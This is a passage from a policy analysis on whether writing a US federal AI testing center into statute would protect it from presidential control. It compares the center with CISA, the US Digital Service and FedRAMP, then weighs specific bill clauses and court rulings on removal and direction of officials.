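The agency's budget also fell. It had about $3 billion when Trump returned to office, and a January 2026 spending agreement proposed $2.6 billion (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels*, 2026). The final law came on 30 April, after a 76-day partial shutdown of the department, and cut CISA's funding by 9% (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*).

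Lawmakers pushed back in the January agreement. In its explanatory statement, they told CISA to keep enough staff for its "statutory missions", maintain at least 10 regional offices and assign at least one cybersecurity adviser to each state and territory. The statement was not legally binding, but lawmakers could at least cite missions that Congress had already defined. Thompson and other Democrats made a similar argument in August, when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to examine whether CISA could still do its job.

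Since then, the administration has both planned to hire at CISA and proposed cutting positions there. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people in 2026, and by September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

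Reports of the proposed funding cut vary because they count different things. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that the request would end about $700 million in programs, but the net reduction would be about $360 million after internal transfers. Cybersecurity Dive put the net reduction at $386 million.

### A Senate-confirmed director

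Under the 2018 act, the head of CISA still needs Senate confirmation, as the under secretary did before. By November 2026 the agency had gone almost two years without a confirmed director. Sean Plankey, Trump's first choice for the job in his second term, withdrew in April after months of delay in the Senate.

Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, wrote that Senate confirmation lets senators vet a nominee before he or she takes over, but also lets them delay the nomination to get something else they want. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities at the White House.

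The law normally limits acting officials to 210 days, though a nomination pauses that limit. Some officials wanted to keep Andersen by calling him the "senior official performing the duties of" the director instead. The directorate had used nearly the same title for Krebs in 2017, before he was confirmed as under secretary. A confirmation requirement therefore does not guarantee that a confirmed person does the job.

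Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir, in early November. At his hearing, LoSapio denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, then planned to hold up the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

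### The US Digital Service

The Obama administration created the US Digital Service in 2014, after the failed launch of the health insurance website HealthCare.gov. The office recruited engineers and designers, often from technology companies, to improve the government's websites and software. Later projects included a free tax-filing service and the Social Security Administration's website, according to The Fiscal Times' *Ramaswamy Out as DOGE Leader* (2025).

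The service belonged to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. No statute established it, but Congress funded it, including $200 million given to it by name in a 2021 pandemic relief law. It continued under the first Trump administration and under Biden.

Michigan Public (2025) described the United States Digital Service (USDS) as "little-known but highly respected". On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that renamed it the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials. DOGE stands for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's effort to shrink the government.

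The order, Federal Register's *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), changed much more than the name:

- It took the service out of OMB and put it under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff.
- It created a temporary organization inside the service, under the same administrator, to carry out the president's efficiency agenda until 4 July 2026.
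- It told each agency to form a team of at least four people to work with the service.
- It told agencies to give the service prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

The order set no end date for the renamed service itself, and it kept some of the old purpose by directing the service to modernize federal software. But the service now also had a political agenda to carry out. In February 2025, 21 of its staff resigned in protest.

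No statute governed the Digital Service, so DOGE could take it over without a change in the law. If Congress had fixed the service's name, duties and place within OMB, Trump would have needed a new law to change them. He could still have replaced its leaders and set up DOGE elsewhere, so a statute might have preserved the office without stopping DOGE.

### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services that companies want to sell to the government. An independent assessor tests each service against a common set of requirements based on NIST's standards. Once one agency has approved a service, other agencies can reuse its work.

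FedRAMP began with a policy memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2011, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, ran the program on that basis for 11 years.

Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, led the House effort to put FedRAMP into law. In the Senate, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored a similar bill with Republican Josh Hawley. The House passed a separate FedRAMP bill and sent it to the Senate, but the text that became law was part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023. Negotiators released that bill in early December 2022. Washington Technology's *Defense policy bill features FedRAMP Authorization Act* (2022) quoted experts who called authorization "the first step to fully and robustly resourcing the program". Biden signed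 the defense bill on 23 December.

The FY2023 NDAA created a "presumption of adequacy" for FedRAMP approvals, which lets a company use one agency's approval with others, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023). Agencies could already reuse approvals, but they often repeated the checks. The law also established a governing board and an advisory committee and required reports to Congress.

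FedRAMP changed after the law passed. As the law required, OMB issued new guidance in July 2024, which also rescinded the original program. FedRAMP's page on the law describes the result as "a new program with the same name". The program survived the change of president in 2025, and the General Services Administration began redesigning it again that March.

The statute will expire on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. If it does expire, OMB could probably continue the program by memorandum under its older powers over the security of federal computer systems. But the presumption of adequacy would lose its basis in law, and agencies might go back to repeating one another's checks.

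### The three cases compared

| | CISA | US Digital Service | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before codification | 11 (2007–2018) | Never codified; renamed after 10 years | 11 (2011–2022) |
| Legislative vehicle | Stand-alone bill | None | NDAA for fiscal 2023 |
| Main sponsors | McCaul (Republican) and Thompson (Democrat) | None | Connolly and Peters (Democrats), Hawley (Republican) |
| Powers gained | No new authority; the status of an agency and a list of duties | Access to agencies' records, by executive order | Presumption that its approvals are adequate for other agencies |
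| Changes of president before codification | Survived 2009 and 2017 | Survived 2017 and 2021; renamed and redirected in 2025 | Survived 2017 and 2021 |
| Changes of president after codification | Survived 2021 and 2025, with deep cuts after the second | – | Survived 2025 |

The three offices went through seven changes of president without a statute, and kept their name and basic purpose in six of them. Once they had a statute, CISA and FedRAMP kept theirs in all three changes. That difference is far too small to show that codification protects an office, especially since the president in the one exception had an unusual plan for that office.

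The three cases are also not a random sample, so they show what is possible but cannot establish a general rule. All are well known, and two ended in a statute. Offices that a new administration quietly closed are harder to find and might suggest a different conclusion. Congress may also be more willing to codify programs that already have broad support, and those programs might have survived without a statute.

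### How well do they fit the AI center?

CISA is the best guide to the politics. Like the AI center, it depends heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation, and conservatives have accused it of policing speech. An office can win a unanimous House vote and still lose a president's support two years later, as CISA did. But CISA's budget is about 260 times the center's, it has its own powers over federal networks, and parts of it were in law long before 2018. It still had thousands of staff after a third were cut, while a similar cut at the center might end whole lines of testing.

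The Digital Service resembles the center more closely in its origins. Both began as small groups of technical experts under Democratic presidents, and Congress funded them without passing a law to establish them. Trump renamed both and brought them closer to his staff. The comparison is weaker on legal powers because the Digital Service, unlike the center, was already part of the White House, where presidents have the most freedom to reorganize.

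FedRAMP's work is the most similar to the center's, since it also involves technical assessments of companies' products. Its law shows that Congress can give such assessments more weight without creating a regulator. But cloud companies that want federal customers have a strong reason to go through FedRAMP's process, whereas the center's tests are voluntary.

### Which routes to a statute worked?

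Offices that began without a statute have gained one through both a stand-alone bill and the NDAA, so supporters of the AI center do not have to depend on the NDAA. The stand-alone route was slow, however. CISA's bill took almost 16 months, even though it had a friendly committee chair, a unanimous House and the administration's support.

The CISA and FedRAMP measures both became law in lame-duck sessions, just after elections in which the House changed hands, to Democrats in 2018 and to Republicans in 2022. An approaching change of majority therefore need not stop a bill that both parties support. However, both chambers had passed CISA's bill before the 2018 election and needed only to settle the final text, and the House had passed a FedRAMP bill before the 2022 election. The current bills on the AI center have not advanced that far.

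Bipartisan sponsorship helped the CISA and FedRAMP measures pass, but the 2024 bills on the AI institute also had it and failed. The difference may be that neither successful measure required Congress to settle a larger dispute. The CISA act explicitly added no powers or money, and FedRAMP's law improved a program that agencies and companies already used.

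## What would a statute change in practice?

H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, would have stopped very little of what the administration did to the center, even if it had been law since January 2025. It would have set the center's name in law and prevented the administration from closing it. But officials could still have changed the mission, fired the director, sent staff to the White House and kept the budget at $10 million. Whether the bill would have prevented the halt to publication is hardest to judge, because that depends on whether a president may make a choice that Congress gave to someone else.

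### The bill applied to real events

If President Biden had signed the bill on 3 January 2025 in the form the committee approved, the Commerce Department would have had until 4 March to establish the center, until 3 April to appoint a director and until 2 July to define the AI systems the law covers. All three deadlines would have fallen during the Trump administration, so officials who had not asked for the law would have carried it out.

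The clauses in the table come from the section on the center in the House Science Committee's text.

| Event | Relevant clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renamings of June 2025 and autumn 2026 | (a)(1) sets the name | Prevented, at least officially |
| New mission, June 2025 | (a)(2) and (c)(1) list the center's work | Unaffected |
| Director removed within days, April 2026 | (b) sets no term and no grounds for removal | Unaffected |
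| Halt to publication, June 2026 | (c)(6) lets the director publish evaluations | Made slightly harder |
| Officials reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | (a)(1) puts the center in NIST, but no clause covers individual staff | Unaffected |
| Budget of $10 million | (j) authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 | Unaffected |

If the statute had been enacted, only Congress could have changed the office's legal name, which clause (a)(1) set as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The administration could still have used another name in speeches and on its website. Trump did this with the Defense Department in September 2025, when he approved "Department of War" as a secondary title while the legal name stayed the same. The statute would also have removed "safety" from the office's name three months before Lutnick did.

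The mission Lutnick gave the center is similar to the duties in clause (c)(1). Both include security testing, voluntary agreements and evaluations of foreign models, and neither includes discrimination or privacy. Lutnick also told the center to oppose foreign regulation. The bill does not mention this, but he could have justified it under the clause on supporting American leadership. The statute would have mattered if he had told the center to test only Chinese models, because clause (c)(1)(C) also requires evaluations of American ones.

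The 2024 House bill would have given critics of the new mission a better argument, because its stated purpose, unlike the 2026 bill's, included safety.

Clause (b) would not protect the director from being removed. It has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the director, and whoever appoints an official can also remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise. The clause requires a director with suitable experience, but experience would not have entitled Burns to keep the job. The three-month deadline for appointing a director covers only the first appointment, so the department could also have left the post vacant after Fall resigned.

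If a statute had placed the center in NIST, moving the whole center out would have required a new law. But the plan that Reuters described would have been hard to challenge, because it involved only three officials and agencies routinely lend staff to the White House. The informal reporting that ABC News described would have been even harder to challenge, because clause (c)(2) requires the director to consult the White House science office and the administration could have called it consultation.

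The bill's budget target of $20 million a year starts in fiscal 2027, so in this scenario it would not have set a target for 2025 or 2026. Appropriators could also have provided less in any year.

If the bill had been law in early 2025, the administration would have needed Congress to agree before closing the institute. That would have been the bill's clearest protection, although the institute was not closed.

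### Could the White House have stopped publication?

Under clause (c)(6), the director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who published nothing would not have broken the law. Courts can order an agency to act only when a law requires a specific action, so a lawsuit to force publication would almost certainly have failed.

The reported instruction of June 2026 is different if it came from the White House, because then someone other than the director made the choice. Budd asked the White House to "continue to allow" CAISI to do its work. Under the statute, he could have written to the director instead and asked who had made the decision.

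Legal scholars disagree about whether the White House could have given that order. The best-known argument for presidential control is *Presidential Administration* (2001) by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice. She argued that when Congress gives a choice to an official who works for the president, courts should read the statute as letting the president direct that choice unless Congress indicates otherwise, which it could do with clear wording. Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash had gone further in *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994), arguing that the Constitution itself gives the president this control.

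Kevin Stack disagreed with Kagan in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006). Congress gives some powers to the president by name, some to an official, and some to an official who needs the president's approval. Stack reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to distinguish these powers if the president controlled them all. Peter Strauss, in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007), accepted that presidents can press officials and fire them, but he thought the decision still belonged to the official. He distinguished an official who defers to the president out of loyalty from one who is legally required to obey.

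On Stack's and Strauss's view, the center's director could lawfully have ignored the instruction, but on Calabresi and Prakash's, the director had to follow it. Kagan's approach would probably also require the director to follow it, since the bill names the director but does not exclude the president.

### What have the courts decided?

The Supreme Court has never settled the question. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), it held that the president could not stop the postmaster general from making a payment that Congress had ordered. That ruling protects an official carrying out a legal duty, but (c)(6) only gives the director discretion. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court left open whether a president may overrule an official on a matter Congress specifically assigned to them, but said the president could fire the official for using that power badly.

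The most important recent decision is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which came three days after Budd's letter. By six votes to three, with Kagan dissenting, the Court struck down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. The decision was about removal, but its reasoning also favors the president's power to direct officials. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the unity of the executive branch would suffer if the president's assistants "could exercise his power against his wishes".

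The president would probably win if this case reached the current Court, though one could argue that publishing test results is not executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court found that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. The center would do none of these. But the Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it might not exempt an office inside the Commerce Department whose director helps make White House policy.

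The president might not need to win it, because he could more simply replace an official who refuses to do what he wants. In 1833 Andrew Jackson wanted to stop keeping the government's money in the Second Bank of the United States. The law gave that choice to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson fired him and appointed Roger Taney, who carried out the plan. The Trump administration could have replaced the center's director in the same way.

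The statute would therefore have made the halt slightly harder. The White House would have needed a director willing to stop publishing, and firing one who refused would have attracted attention.

### Could a company have blocked a report?

The consent rule for companies' information, in clause (e)(2)(A), would have created another obstacle to publication.

This would not have affected most of the reports on Chinese models, because CAISI could download those models without the developers' help. But the July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 also covered versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that only those companies could supply. The bill leaves unclear whether a test score counts as information from the developer. If it does, each company could have kept its own models' scores out of the report.

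A law meant to strengthen the center could thus have led it to publish less. Congress could still have asked for the scores, because exemptions from public records law do not let agencies withhold information from Congress.

### What would the center have gained?

Congress would have received a yearly report on the center. Clause (i) requires the report to go to two committees within 90 days of the president's budget request. The administration sent its fiscal 2027 request in April 2026, so the first report would have been due around July, soon after CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing. The report would have had to cover, among other things, the center's consultations with other agencies, including the White House science office.

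A vague report could have met these requirements, and Congress would have had little chance of getting a court to order a better one. But committees can summon the Secretary to a hearing, ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, or attach conditions to NIST's next budget. A statute would make these tools more effective, because a senator asking why the center has not evaluated an American model could cite a legal duty instead of an action plan that the administration is free to drop.

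The center could also have paid some specialists much more. Clause (d) sets the limit at the vice president's salary, about $290,000 in 2025, far above the pay for most of the positions in NIST's fiscal 2027 request. But the center could hardly have used this power in full without a larger budget, because fifteen experts at the maximum would have cost more than $4 million a year before benefits, over 40 percent of its $10 million.

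Developers would have been more certain that material they shared would stay confidential, because clause (e)(1) would have exempted it from public records requests even if it did not meet the usual tests for exemption. Some companies might have shared more as a result.

Clause (c)(4) would also have given the director a right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy. If other agencies helped the White House draft its June 2026 order on testing models, the director would have been entitled to join them, and could also have claimed a place in Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Courts would probably not have enforced this right, but an excluded director could have complained to Congress, at some risk to his or her job.

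### What would the center still have lacked?

Clause (j) would not have provided any money, and access to models would have remained voluntary under clause (c)(1)(B).

Even money that Congress appropriates may not reach the center. A 1974 law generally requires presidents to spend it, but the law is hard to enforce. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued, partly because it doubted that the groups suing him could rely on the 1974 law. The center's funding is less secure than that aid was, because its $10 million is only a maximum.

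The bill sets no minimum number of employees either. Under clause (d)(1), the Secretary "may" appoint the staff that the Secretary considers necessary. The statute would therefore not have prevented the layoffs NIST planned in February 2025 or staff losses like CISA's.

### Could a statute leave the center worse off?

The first argument that codification could do harm concerns the mandate. A member of the House Science Committee proposed adding misalignment and sabotage by models to the bill, then withdrew the amendment. A future director who wanted to avoid studying these topics could cite that withdrawal.

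Another risk is that a Secretary who wanted a smaller center could cite clause (f)(1) to justify moving research on the safety and robustness of AI systems to NIST's laboratories. Under that clause, the director is to avoid "unnecessary duplication" with NIST's work under section 22A, the older AI provision, which covers such research.

In this scenario, the section on the center would have expired on 3 January 2030, about a year into the next president's term. The existing office has no expiry date. NIST could keep running it after the statute lapsed, but an administration that wanted to close it could claim that Congress had chosen to let it end. To renew the section, supporters would have to win another vote, after failing to pass a bill in 2024 and 2026.

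The risk of a weak mandate seems modest. Clause (a)(2) covers "risks related to artificial intelligence systems" in general, and the director may take any other action needed to carry out the center's activities. A director could study misalignment, and NIST would keep its general powers.

The consent rule is the more serious danger. It would let the company make some decisions that NIST can now make for itself. It could also outlast the administration that stopped CAISI from publishing, so a later director who wanted to publish more might not be able to.

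### Which clauses would change the results?

**Compulsory publication** would make the biggest difference. Congress could require the center to publish each evaluation within a set period, such as 60 days, leaving out classified material and details that would help an attacker. It could also require the center to tell the committees about any report it held back, and state that test scores do not belong to the company whose model was tested. A White House order to stop publishing would then conflict with a clear statutory duty, as in *Kendall*.

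Courts can enforce duties set by statute. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down a public database showing how it released money to agencies. Two watchdog groups sued because a law required the database. They won, and it was back online in August.

**A fixed term** would do little by itself to protect a director from being fired. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a federal attorney before the end of his four-year term. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his.

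A fixed term would protect the director only if the law also limited the reasons for removal. *Slaughter* makes such limits much riskier, but it may not rule them out for this position. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would probably be an "inferior officer", meaning one supervised by someone the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court had twice upheld limits on removing inferior officers, and that *Slaughter* did not explicitly address them.

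A limit on the president's power to remove the center's director would be easier to defend in court because the center has no power over companies. If Congress also let the center license auditors or order tests, courts would have more reason to insist that the president be able to remove the director. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between giving the center more power and protecting its director from removal.

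**Advance notice** is a weaker safeguard. Congress could require 30 days' notice, with reasons, before the Secretary removed the director or sent staff to another agency. The law already required such notice for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, but Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving it. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Notice about moving staff might be more useful than notice about removals, because it does not affect the president's power to fire.

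**A minimum budget**, such as "not less than $20 million", would have to go into the yearly appropriations law itself to bind NIST.

**Compulsory access** would also need new wording. The draft Great American AI Act would provide some indirectly, through its licensed auditors.

Congress could avoid much of the dispute over presidential control by creating its own testing office. The *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An office like the Government Accountability Office could publish its findings without White House approval. It would still need developers to cooperate, and it would depend on Congress for money. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when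 lawmakers cut off its funding.
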